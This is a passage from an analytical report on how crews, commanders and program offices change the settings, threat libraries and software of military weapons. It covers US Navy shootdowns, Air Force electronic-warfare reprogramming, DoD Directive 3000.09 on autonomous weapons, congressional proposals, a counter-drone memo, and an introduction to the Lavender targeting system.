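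The investigators judged the decision to shoot "wrong when measured across the totality of information available", according to the same partisan site. In other words, the crew could have worked out that the jets were friendly from the information they had, despite the broken equipment. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy says little about settings. It blames too few chances for the cruiser to train with the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for sailors speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake. On *Vincennes*, one officer had suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but this did not change the outcome.

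### What the captain's authority rests on

A captain can safely hold this much authority partly because the designers limit the options by deciding what a doctrine statement can contain. The Department of Defense specification requires manuals that explain the system's capabilities and limitations to the people who develop a ship's doctrine. But limiting the options did not prevent any of these incidents, since stand-by was a permitted mode for the Phalanx and Rogers was authorized to turn his key.

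The Navy relies on training to guide captains within those limits, and the three crews differed widely in preparation. *Stark*'s crew had barely practised using their last line of defence, and *Gettysburg*'s had trained too little with the aircraft they were protecting. The *Vincennes* case is the strongest evidence of the three that training is not enough, because the Navy rated that crew in its highest category. The crew had missed two regional exercises because the ship deployed early, but in the Philippines they had practised picking out attackers from ordinary air traffic. The captain and his advisers all testified that they had been well prepared.

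The Navy also holds one person answerable for the result, but has done so unevenly. Brindel lost his command, received a reprimand and left the Navy, as did his tactical action officer. Rogers was cleared. Crist wanted to send a private letter of censure to the adviser who had not checked the altitude, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. The cases differed, since Brindel was answering for his ship's readiness and Rogers for a decision made within a minute. Even so, a captain who compared them could have concluded that firing was safer for his career. In its release after the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the Navy said only that it had taken "appropriate accountability actions", according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

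A captain can answer for a setting only if he knows what it is. On *Stark*, Brindel apparently did not know the mode of his gun, and his officers did not know which state of readiness he wanted. At each change of watch, officers could compare the modes shown on the consoles with the captain's written orders. This check would take a few minutes, and it would probably have exposed both misunderstandings before the fighter took off.

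## Electronic-warfare reprogramming: an authorised way to change weapon software quickly

The captain of an Aegis ship can write a new rule for the ship's weapons on board, but an American fighter pilot cannot change the data in the equipment that warns of enemy radars. Those data come from a laboratory that may be thousands of miles away. If they are wrong, the pilot can report the problem, and the laboratory aims to answer an emergency request within about a day. The pilot's commander has a say in whether to load the new data.

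### What a threat library does

An air-defence battery usually has to track an aircraft by radar to hit it, so military aircraft carry receivers that detect radar signals. The receiver measures features of each signal, such as its frequency and pulse rate, and checks them against a threat library, a data file that describes the radars the crew may meet and how the aircraft should respond to each. A match may put a warning on the pilot's display, start a jammer or release chaff. Some Army vehicles carry jammers that use similar data to block the radio signals that set off roadside bombs.

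Suppose an enemy missile radar transmits at 9.0 gigahertz and sends 1,000 pulses a second, and the library accepts any signal within 2 per cent of both figures. If the enemy changes the rate to 1,100 pulses, the receiver no longer finds a match, and the pilot may get no warning even though nothing on the aircraft is broken. A tolerance of 15 per cent would cover the new signal, but it would also cover a cargo ship's navigation radar at 9.4 gigahertz and 1,050 pulses. A crew that gets a missile warning from every passing ship will soon stop believing the warnings. These numbers are invented, but the programmers of a real library face the same choice between missed threats and false alarms.

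The enemy decides when a library entry goes out of date. Every aircraft with the old entry is then vulnerable until someone corrects it, so the armed forces want to make corrections within hours or days.

Friendly and civilian radars need entries too. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), the manual that governs this work, labels the data red for adversaries, gray for other foreign forces, blue for American systems and white for commercial ones. American radars sold abroad are harder to classify because the same type may belong to either side. An F-16 pilot's attack on a Patriot radar in 2003 showed how dangerous misidentification can be, whatever caused it in that case.

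### From a strange signal to a new file

Intelligence analysts or a unit can start the process. A squadron in San Antonio compares intercepted signals with their known limits and flags any that fall outside them. A unit starts the process when its aircrew report that their equipment missed or misread something. The wing's electronic-warfare officer then sends a change request to the major command above the wing, such as Air Combat Command, and a copy to the reprogramming centre that writes the data. Units can also request a change when they want to use the equipment differently.

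The major command checks the request and assigns the work to the centre, which for most fighters is the 53rd Electronic Warfare Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The command is responsible for flying the missions, and it decides whether a complaint deserves work. The programmers therefore cannot dismiss a complaint as easily as the Bureau of Ordnance could in 1942, when it judged complaints about its own torpedoes.

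The centre also asks intelligence analysts whether the enemy radar has really changed, but it starts writing a response without waiting for their answer. This seems a sensible risk, since waiting could lose hours and the centre can discard the file if it turns out to be unnecessary.

Engineers next work out how the new signal affects the aircraft's equipment. They may recommend doing nothing, changing tactics, rewriting the data or software, modifying the hardware or buying new hardware. Meanwhile, the centre sends units a message that describes the problem and recommends interim measures. The Patriot office's warning of February 1991 lacked such advice.

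If a new file is needed, the centre tests it in the laboratory, using real equipment, a simulation or engineering analysis, and flight-tests it if required. The centre normally also checks that the file works with the ground equipment that maintainers use to load and test it. In an emergency, it can send out new data before making this check, but it must always make the check before sending out a new operational flight program, the code that runs the electronic-warfare equipment.

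The exemption is narrow, and its most likely result is that a maintainer's tester reports a fault that does not exist. The centre then tells maintainers to ignore the report and asks for the tester to be corrected. The laboratory test is still compulsory, but analysis alone can satisfy the requirement, so a pilot could depend on an emergency file that has never run on real equipment.

### Who decides to load it

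The centre cannot order anyone to load the new file. It sends the major command and the units a message explaining what the file does and what will happen if they load it or don't. The major command's operations director, or the electronic-warfare staff of the air commander in the theatre, may then approve it. The Department of the Air Force describes this approval as "authorization, not direction, to load software". The wing's electronic-warfare officer advises the commander, who makes the final decision on which software to load.

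Commanders have limited freedom over these changes. Higher authorities can direct units to load a change on combat aircraft, and in an emergency units must act immediately. The flying unit's commander still decides whether missions can go ahead before the change is in place. An 8th Fighter Wing instruction requires both direction from the major command and approval from the operations group commander, then calls for everyone to act without delay. The major command can also speed up the process by issuing a standing authorisation in advance.

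After the maintainers load the file, the unit has 72 hours to report this to the major command and the centre, giving the start and stop times of each reprogramming action and any problems. The wing also keeps a current list of the software on each of its electronic-warfare systems. Together these records make a fairly good configuration log, although people have to fill it in.

A new threat library falls between an employment setting and an engineering change. Field crews cannot write one, but the Air Force does not count a change to mission data alone as a modification of the aircraft, so no modification proposal is needed. A change to the flight program goes through a slower system of technical orders. The Air Force can update threat libraries quickly because designers separated the data that an enemy can make obsolete from the code that uses them.

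### Emergency, urgent and routine changes

The unit that asks for a change chooses one of three priorities, and the major command and the centre then review the request.

| Priority | When it applies | How the centre works | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | The fault could kill or seriously injure people, cause extensive damage, seriously threaten national security, or prevent an adequate response to a threat when the situation demands immediate action | Around the clock, dropping all other work | Goal of release within 24 hours |
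| Urgent | The fault could seriously threaten a mission's effectiveness or cause injury, or prevents an adequate response to a threat outside an emergency | Normal hours, ahead of everything except emergencies | Goal of reaching units within 72 hours |
| Routine | The equipment will probably still respond correctly, and any errors are minor and endanger nobody | As part of the next scheduled update | No fixed limit for the centre; units get a date for loading |

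The 24 and 72 hours start once someone has validated the need for the change. They exclude the time it takes the crew to fly home and report, the command to consider the request and, for an emergency, the maintainers to load the change onto every aircraft. The emergency goal also depends on how complex the change is. One passage of the manual requires urgent changes to reach the field within 72 hours, but another lets the command and the centre negotiate the deadline.

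### The Army's central team

Reprogramming was slow in the 1991 Gulf War because the Army lacked a good way to deliver software. When radar threats around Kuwait changed, engineers at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey wrote new software, flew to each aviation unit and installed it by hand, one helicopter at a time, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Reprogramming Analysis Team Program Office 25 Yrs. & Beyond*. Exercises in the late 1980s had already pointed to the problem. In December 1991 the Army made one of its commands responsible for rapid reprogramming, which led to the Army Reprogramming Analysis Team. By February 1996 the team was testing new ways of distributing software from an aircraft carrier with the Air Force and Navy, according to Army Aviation.

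The Army's rules are in Army Regulation 525-15, revised in 2016. FAS quotes a passage that requires the Army's acquisition chief to make sure that sensor-based weapons have reprogrammable software for detecting and classifying signatures. Pentagon policy similarly requires autonomous weapons to be quickly reprogrammable.

*Army Reprogramming Analysis Team* (Fox, 2024) describes four steps much like the Air Force's: identify the threat, choose a response, write the software and distribute it. About 183 people do this work for the whole Army, and soldiers send them reports of anything odd the equipment does.

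Army units seem to have more freedom than Air Force wings in loading new software. The team writes different packages for different regions, because a convoy in the Middle East faces different threats from a helicopter in the Pacific. It posts the tested software on a secure portal, and soldiers download the version for the region where they are or expect to go. The U.S. Army's *Army Improves Software against Electronic Warfare Threats* (2016) says commanders can install it when and where they choose. The choice of package is therefore an employment setting, and a unit that picked the wrong region could have tested software that does not recognise the local threats.

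### Exercises

The Air Force uses the code name PACER WARE for real changes and SERENE BYTE for the exercises that rehearse them. An exercise directed by Air Force headquarters normally covers the whole process, from collecting intelligence to checking the changed equipment in combat units. Exercises run by major commands mainly test whether emergency data reach the units and whether the communications work, while wing exercises mainly give people practice. A unit commander can decline to take part in a major command's exercise but must report a reason, such as a deployment. Luke Air Force Base's *Serene Byte/Pacer Ware Procedures* (2024) shows that at least one training base recently updated its local rules for both real changes and exercises.

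The 24- and 72-hour figures are goals and do not show how fast the centres actually work. The Air Force may have been dissatisfied. Aronson (2023), an officer in the spectrum warfare wing, reported that the wing was evaluating a faster process to suit wartime timelines. The general commanding Air Combat Command told him that units had to be able to reprogram "at the speed of relevance".

### The F-35's mission data

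On the F-35 fighter, the files trigger warnings, direct what the sensors search for and help the aircraft combine the sensors' detections, according to a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reposted in the aviation forum thread *This really is a turkey isn't it?*. A government laboratory writes the files for American F-35s. A separate military unit tests them in the laboratory and in flight, and DOT&E approves the unit's test plans.

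DOT&E has criticised the laboratory's equipment more than once. While the laboratory was producing files for the Block 3F software, DOT&E found that it had cumbersome software tools and outdated or incomplete hardware, and that it could not fully test the files under realistic, stressful conditions. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, formal operational testing of the aircraft began late because the test teams were waiting for the final flight software and its accompanying mission data. The teams flew the first open-air mission trial in December 2018. The same report called for significant further investment for the laboratory to support the next version, Block 4.

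These findings are several years old and mostly concern preparing complete sets of files for a new aircraft. The laboratory might still be able to correct a single entry quickly. The poor test equipment is more worrying, because a commander deciding whether to load a file has to rely on the laboratory's tests.

The F-35's flight software shows how slow and error-prone changing code can be. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the year to September 2025, describes a version that developers planned to finish in three iterations but which needed at least 13. It had been in flight testing for more than 45 months without reaching the field, whereas each of the two previous versions took 13 months. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports against its capabilities that year, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E saw as a sign of inadequate integration and regression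 testing. These problems concern flight software rather than mission data, but a response to a new threat could face the same delays if it required changes to both.

### What the arrangement gets right, and what it costs

A submarine captain in 1943 who distrusted his torpedoes' exploder could obey orders, argue or secretly disconnect it. An American aircrew today can report a problem on a form that a command must consider, and in an emergency the reprogramming centre drops its other work to deal with it. Aircrews therefore have much less reason to change anything in secret, and the centre can learn from their reports. One organisation tests the new file, so squadrons do not have to invent their own fixes. The unit that has to fly with the file usually gets a chance to object to it.

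Reporting is still weak where it depends on pilots' memory. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset their mission systems in flight, and DOT&E says they have historically underreported these resets in debriefs. The aircraft's logistics system cannot log the resets automatically, so the reliability figures look better than they should. DOT&E wants the logistics system's replacement to record them.

Central testing also means a mistake at the centre can reach every aircraft that loads the file. A commander can refuse the file, but usually has no laboratory to find the mistake. Loading it on a few aircraft first would help, but there probably would not be time in an emergency.

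Foreign air forces that buy American electronic-warfare equipment depend on the centres even more. The Department of the Air Force's centres write the mission data for many of these customers, who pay for the support. Changes for these customers follow the same process as American ones, but the United States also reviews what it is willing to disclose. A buyer that urgently needs a new library for its aircraft may therefore have to wait for a political decision as well as a technical one.

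The most serious drawback is that reprogramming depends on communications. Air Force centres send changes mainly over the Pentagon's secret network, and an enemy that can alter its radars may well be able to attack that network too. The squadron in San Antonio must have a back-up location for its emergency analysis, but this does not help a wing that has lost its connection. The wing would have to keep flying with a library it knows is wrong and rely on interim tactics, such as avoiding the radar or choosing other targets. If it lost the connection before the centre's first warning arrived, it might not even know that the library was wrong.

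## The US directive on autonomous weapons and what it says about modifications

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) governs weapons that can select their own targets. It requires senior officials to approve some changes to these weapons and testers to examine others, and it lets commanders make the rest themselves. Whether a change needs senior approval often depends on whether the weapon would "substantially differ" from the one the officials approved before, but the directive does not define that phrase.

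### Which text is in force

The Pentagon issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 and the current one in January 2023. The first version created an extra review for weapons above a certain level of autonomy, but its scope was so unclear that some Pentagon leaders treated it as a barrier to building such weapons, according to Lawfare. The 2023 revision was meant to clear this up. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart, a set of ethical principles and a working group to advise on reviews, but placed no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

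According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, President Trump then ordered another update by early September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Before formal development begins, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This applies even if an operator supervises the weapon. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs both approvals, even if its crews rarely use the autonomous mode.

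Four kinds of weapon are exempt from both approvals. The first is a semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode. The second is an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, rather than people, to protect a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle from very fast or very numerous attacks. The third exemption is similar but covers supervised weapons that protect drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The fourth covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which probably includes some jammers.

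Patriot in automatic mode and an Aegis ship with an automatic doctrine statement both seem to fit the exemption for local defence. Yet Patriot's automatic mode contributed to the death of an American pilot in 2003. The exemption reflects how little time a crew has when missiles are approaching, rather than a good safety record. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

### What commanders may not do

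Under paragraph 2.12.c, combatant commanders, who head the American military's regional and functional commands, must ensure that nobody without senior approval uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. This is the directive's most direct limit on changes in the field.

Because of the word "employs", a Patriot battery would arguably lose the exemption without being modified if its crew took cover and left it on automatic, as StrategyPage claimed one crew did in 2003.

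Combatant commanders must also use these weapons consistently with their design, testing, operator training and approval. In effect, they must stay within the tested range, even if the console allows other settings. But these officers rank far above those who command a battery or a ship. The directive does not list the settings that a captain or a crew may change, so those limits have to come from manuals, orders and the weapon itself.

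The directive does not expressly require a configuration log either. The weapon's technology must be auditable, its display must give operators clear feedback on its status, and the test office, DOT&E, sets standards for collecting data after the weapon enters service. A weapon could probably meet all these requirements without recording who switched its mode.

### Operating states and the paths between them

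The directive's testing rules use two technical terms. An operating state is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which means a description of how the weapon is set up at a given moment. A state transition matrix is a table of which states the weapon can move between. Here is one for an invented gun that protects a base from drones:

| From | To safe | To search | To consent | To automatic |
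|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: cannot fire | – | Yes | No | No |
| Search: tracks objects but cannot fire | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Consent: fires only at targets the operator approves | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Automatic: fires unless the operator stops it | Yes | No | Yes | – |

An operator who wants automatic fire has to go through the consent state, where the screen shows the proposed targets. Crews complain that this wastes time, so the designers add a direct path from search to automatic by changing one "no" in the table to "yes". The gun behaves as before in each of its four states, so testing them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But it can now start firing at a list of targets that nobody has looked at, which may include the base's own drones.

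Under the directive, a new or revised operating state needs additional tests tailored to it, while a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. DOT&E decides how much testing each change gets.

The matrix grows quickly as states are added. Four states have 12 possible transitions between them, and five have 20. Adding whether the gun's identification equipment is working and whether its link to headquarters is up to the four-state description would produce 16 states and 240 possible transitions. The 2003 order that moved Patriot launchers from standby to ready, with the battery in automatic mode, caused a transition of this kind.

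It is unclear whether each value of a setting creates a separate operating state. The definition is broad enough to cover both a Patriot review time of zero seconds and an automatic mode. But the testing rules apply to changes made to the system after its initial operational test. A crew that chooses a permitted but untested combination of settings has not clearly changed the system. If it has not, the main protection is the combatant commander's duty to use the weapon consistently with its testing.

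### Testing a change, and making it quickly

The directive requires regression testing of any change made after the initial operational test, to show that the change has not degraded "critical safety features". Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and the tests must identify any new operating states that the change created.

The directive also requires tests of a weapon that uses AI to confirm that its developers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Before the weapon enters service, the reviewing officials must verify that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive sets no time limit in hours or days, whereas the Air Force's goals for threat libraries do.

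These requirements are compatible if the developers prepare the tests in advance. A program office with a large set of recorded and simulated engagements can test new software against all of them overnight. An office that designs its tests only after finding a fault will be under pressure to skip some.

A newer Pentagon instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, adds another check on software changes, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and developers must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. These records cover how the software was developed, but not what crews later did with its settings.

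The Pentagon may not have enough people to apply these rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds. The directive relies on DOT&E to decide which changes need new tests, so a smaller office may order fewer tests even if the rules stay the same.

Monitoring after deployment may be weak as well. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey in which officials on three of ten military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey does not show that anyone broke the directive. But the directive requires monitoring for changes in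 a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing, and officials who do not know whether monitoring will happen have probably not planned for it.

### Four changes to one drone

A hypothetical armed drone shows how the rules work together. The three officials have approved it to search open desert for mobile missile launchers and attack them by itself. It also has a semi-autonomous mode, in which an operator selects each target.

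| Change | Commander or program office can probably go ahead | Probably needs a new senior review | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patrol area | Another stretch of similar desert | A port city full of civilian trucks and cranes | None if the area is within the tested range |
| New target class | A newer model of the same launcher | Supply trucks | Needed in both cases |
| Software patch | A correction to the map display | A retrained recognition model that picks out targets differently | Needed in both cases, much more for the model |
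| Semi-autonomous to autonomous mode | The officials approved both modes | The weapon had only a semi-autonomous mode | Needed for any new mode and the ways into it |

The patrol area is the most clearly an employment setting of the four settings. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within an area and a time that match the commander's intentions, so someone has to be able to enter that area and time. A new area becomes a problem when its surroundings differ so much from the test conditions that the test results no longer apply.

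Adding supply trucks to the drone's targets could lead it to attack far more civilians, even if it recognised trucks as well as it recognises missile launchers. Many civilian vehicles look like an army truck and few look like a missile launcher, so the drone would meet far more objects that resemble its target.

The program office changes the software, and the crew only receive the patch. Even the map correction needs regression testing, because a fault in the map could send the drone to the wrong place.

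The last change, switching the drone to autonomous mode, depends almost entirely on whether officials approved both modes before the drone reached the unit. If they did, a commander can order the switch under the conditions of that approval. If engineers add an autonomous mode to a weapon that had none, the change needs approval before formal development and again before use, because it turns a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Supervised weapons for local defence and weapons covered by another exemption do not need this approval.

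An operator can also switch a weapon from semi-autonomous to autonomous operation without touching the mode control. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular flotilla, but not a type of ship. An operator who tells a drone to attack any launcher of a certain model in a certain valley has selected a type, so the drone is operating autonomously under the directive's definition, even if its screen displays "semi-autonomous".

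### Where "substantially differ" leaves room for dispute

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that they fall outside the scope of the approval. The need for a new review therefore depends on how broad the earlier approval was. A drone approved for use against missile launchers in desert terrain needs a new review before it is sent to a port. If officials approved it for use against military vehicles anywhere in the Middle East, it may not need one to operate at the port or to target supply trucks. A service that expects to make changes thus has good reason to seek a broad approval, but officials would have to grant it without test results for most of the conditions it covers.

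The service also makes the first judgement about whether its change needs a review. It can get advice from the working group but does not have to ask for it.

The text is also unclear about whether an unaltered weapon needs a new review when it is put to a new use. The rule covers "modified versions" of approved weapons, and a drone that starts flying over a port with the same software might not count as one. Similarly, the Air Force does not treat a change to mission data alone, such as a threat library, as a modification of the aircraft. But the directive's list includes missions, environments and target sets, which can all change while the software stays the same. The list makes more sense if a new use can require a new review.

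Engineers and commanders may disagree about what counts as a substantial difference in an algorithm. Suppose retraining raises the share of launchers the drone recognises from 90 to 93 per cent, but also raises its false matches from one to three in every thousand civilian trucks. An engineer could fairly call this a modest update of the same model, but if the drone passes 2,000 trucks a week, it now wrongly matches six of them instead of two. A sensible test of "substantially" would be how much the update changes the weapon's effects on people and objects outside its target set, since those effects can change a lot even when most of the code stays the same.

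Small changes can also add up. If each monthly update altered the drone's decision on 2 per cent of objects, a year of updates could alter it on as many as 24 per cent. Under the directive, the baseline is the approved weapon rather than last month's version, so a service should assess the combined effect of all twelve updates. It can do so only if it has kept the approved version and tests each new version against it.

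### The waiver for urgent need

If a review would take too long to meet an "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. Commanders in the field cannot grant a waiver, and the directive gives them no emergency power to go beyond the approved uses on their own.

The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the section of the directive that sets out what the officials must verify. It does not cover the testing section or the duty to legally review a new or modified weapon. A weapon under a waiver should therefore still have its safety features tested, but fewer senior people would see the results. The directive sets no date on which a waiver must end.

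Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* now requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the current directive or one that replaces it. The notice must identify the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

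The committees cannot use the notice to block a waiver, and the weapon may have been in action for a month before they hear of it. The section leaves a larger gap by requiring notice only of waivers. If a service decides that its modified drone is not substantially different from the approved one, it needs no waiver, and this section does not require anyone to tell Congress.

### Senator Gallego's objections

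The president's June order alarmed some members of Congress. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the order's 90-day deadline and its aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He argued that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

His most distinctive argument starts from the fact that American forces depend on other countries for airfields, ports and permission to fly through their airspace. If an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in one of those countries, its government might withdraw that access. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause such an accident by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong target.

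Gallego gave no evidence that an enemy was planning this, and in one of his six questions he asked whether the Pentagon had studied it. But the argument should matter to officers who care mainly about winning wars, because it gives a military reason to test weapons well. It also applies to field changes, since a weapon may be easier to trick in a setting that nobody has tested against deception.

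The letter does not identify a clause that the Pentagon should keep, and some changes to the directive could make it both faster and safer. Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. Defining "substantially differ" clearly, with examples, would spare the military services from preparing unnecessary reviews and make necessary ones harder to avoid.

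### What Congress may put into law

The Pentagon can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 would put the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each weapon's selection of targets, and a central repository would hold records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

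The repository might have helped before the 2003 shootdowns, because operational tests had already shown that Patriot confused aircraft with missiles. The targeting records would help investigators find out why a weapon selected its target. They would not necessarily show who had changed its settings beforehand, unless the Pentagon interpreted "logic" to include them.

The provisions were not final by mid-November. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its version of the act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate had failed to open debate on the committee's version eight days earlier. Staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire if Congress does not enact one before 3 January 2027. The autonomy provisions could well return, because they largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris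 Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee in the new Congress.

The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says this command would have its own budget and authority over operational testing. Users would gain more influence over the weapons they receive, which could reduce the separation between crews and designers that contributed to Patriot's problems. But a command under orders to field drones quickly would also judge whether they were ready. The Newport torpedo station had a similar conflict of interest when it tested its own exploder.

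Hegseth is already building a command of this kind. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that Hegseth could delegate existing powers to it if Congress passes no new law. Support in Congress was uncertain in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

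Both chambers' bills would also make it easier for the armed services to repair their own equipment, although Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that the measure may not survive. Being able to repair a weapon is different from having permission to change what it attacks. But field technicians with the tools and software for repairs may also be able to make changes that only the manufacturer could make before, so it becomes more important to record their work.

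### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for weapons that stop drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer published what appears to be the Pentagon's announcement, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which uses the department's new name. The memo bars the services from repeating a safety review that a weapon has already passed in the same configuration and for the same use, unless an important change has introduced a new risk.

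This rule sensibly avoids duplicate reviews. If the Army has reviewed an interceptor for guarding a desert airfield, the Air Force learns little by reviewing it again for the same job at another one. But "configuration" could mean only the hardware and software version, or it could also include settings such as the engagement mode. If it means only the version, a base could switch a weapon from consent to automatic mode and rely on the old review.

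The exception has a similar weakness. Someone has to decide that a change creates a new risk before there is a review, even though finding new risks is one purpose of a review. The people who gave the invented gun a direct path from search to automatic would probably have said that the change created no new risk, since every state worked as before.

The safety review matters more for these weapons than for most because a supervised weapon that shoots down drones over a staffed base would usually be exempt from the directive's senior approvals. If the service also reuses an old safety review, the main remaining checks are the testing rules and the legal review. Under the memo, the legal review should generally be finished within 10 days after the reviewers receive the necessary information.

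The memo also changes the incentives of the people who approve weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a central task force. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim or time-limited approval while the paperwork continues. Hegseth issued a corrected version dated 5 November. The corrections concerned who handles legal support and reviews, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrected version tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

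Recording the harm caused by delay is a good idea because it is easy to overlook, as when a base loses people to a drone while a defence awaits approval. But the published accounts don't mention a matching duty to record the risk of approving a weapon too soon. An official who refuses has to defend the decision in writing, so doubtful cases will tend to be approved. Requiring a signed explanation for approvals as well as refusals would correct this with little extra work.

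The memo affects which weapons and configurations a commander has, but it does not change the rules on using them in operations.

### When speed is worth the risk

Two simple costs explain most of the disagreement over speed. Let *d* be the number of days a test takes, *L* the expected loss from each day without the change, *q* the chance that the change has a serious fault the test would catch, and *H* the harm that fault would do. Waiting for the test costs *d* × *L*, and skipping it costs *q* × *H*. Skipping is better only when

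*d* > *q* × *H* / *L*.

Suppose a base expects one damaging drone attack every 100 days, and a software change would stop half of them. Each day of waiting then allows an average of 0.005 attacks that the change would have stopped. Suppose also that one change in 50 has a fault that would bring down a friendly aircraft, and that this would be as bad as ten drone attacks. Skipping the test then does as much expected harm as 0.2 attacks. The break-even point is 40 days, so a ten-day test is worth doing, but a six-month test would do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and in practice *q* is the hardest to estimate, especially for a weapon with few recorded engagements.

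People who want more speed are right that a test can be too slow to be worth doing and that the enemy will not wait for it. Hegseth calls small drones "the defining threat of our time", and American bases have had a surge of unauthorised drone flights. The directive accepts some risk, stating that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never engaging targets.

Their opponents can cite the standby arrangement that Patriot commanders improvised in 2003 without testing it. But a short drill would probably have been enough of a test, so the case is a much stronger argument for quick tests than for skipping tests or keeping the old process. An easier option is often to make the change at once but require an operator's consent for every shot until the tests are finished. Many small drones are slow enough for this, though some missile attacks are too fast.

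### Britain, Article 36 and the UN talks

The main British rules, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive called JSP 936, deal with dependable AI across the armed forces and throughout a system's life. The American directive instead requires senior review of weapons based on how autonomously they select targets, whether or not they use AI. A weapon that fires automatically under hand-written rules could therefore fall under the American directive but outside JSP 936. A learned model that only suggests targets to an operator would fall under JSP 936 but would not need the American senior review. The British approach is better suited to catching a retrained model in a weapon that still needs a person's permission to fire.

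Britain is also bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

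Article 36 does not mention modifications, so a government has to decide when a changed weapon has become a new one. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function. By that standard, adding supply trucks to the drone's targets would probably require a review, but moving the drone to a similar stretch of desert would not. The US directive is more explicit and requires a legal review of any intended modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It does not explain whether a change of settings counts as a modification, so the need for a review can be disputed under the directive as well as Article 36.

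Governments have also spent years discussing autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's expert group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Its mandate was to draft elements of a possible international instrument and report to the review conference in November 2026.

In 2023 the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets an autonomous weapon can engage, and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Many of these limits would be employment settings on the weapon. Even if a state accepted them at the UN and set them correctly at the factory, a unit could still widen them in the field if nothing prevented it.

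## Lavender: changing the threshold of a learned targeting system

Lavender is an Israeli military computer system that, according to officers who used it, recommended people in the Gaza Strip as targets. It is not a weapon and cannot fire. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, also distinguishes it from a weapon because a person decides separately whether to strike. This report includes Lavender because one officer says his unit widened the range of people it attacked by lowering a single number, the decision threshold. The Israeli military denies that it chose targets this way.

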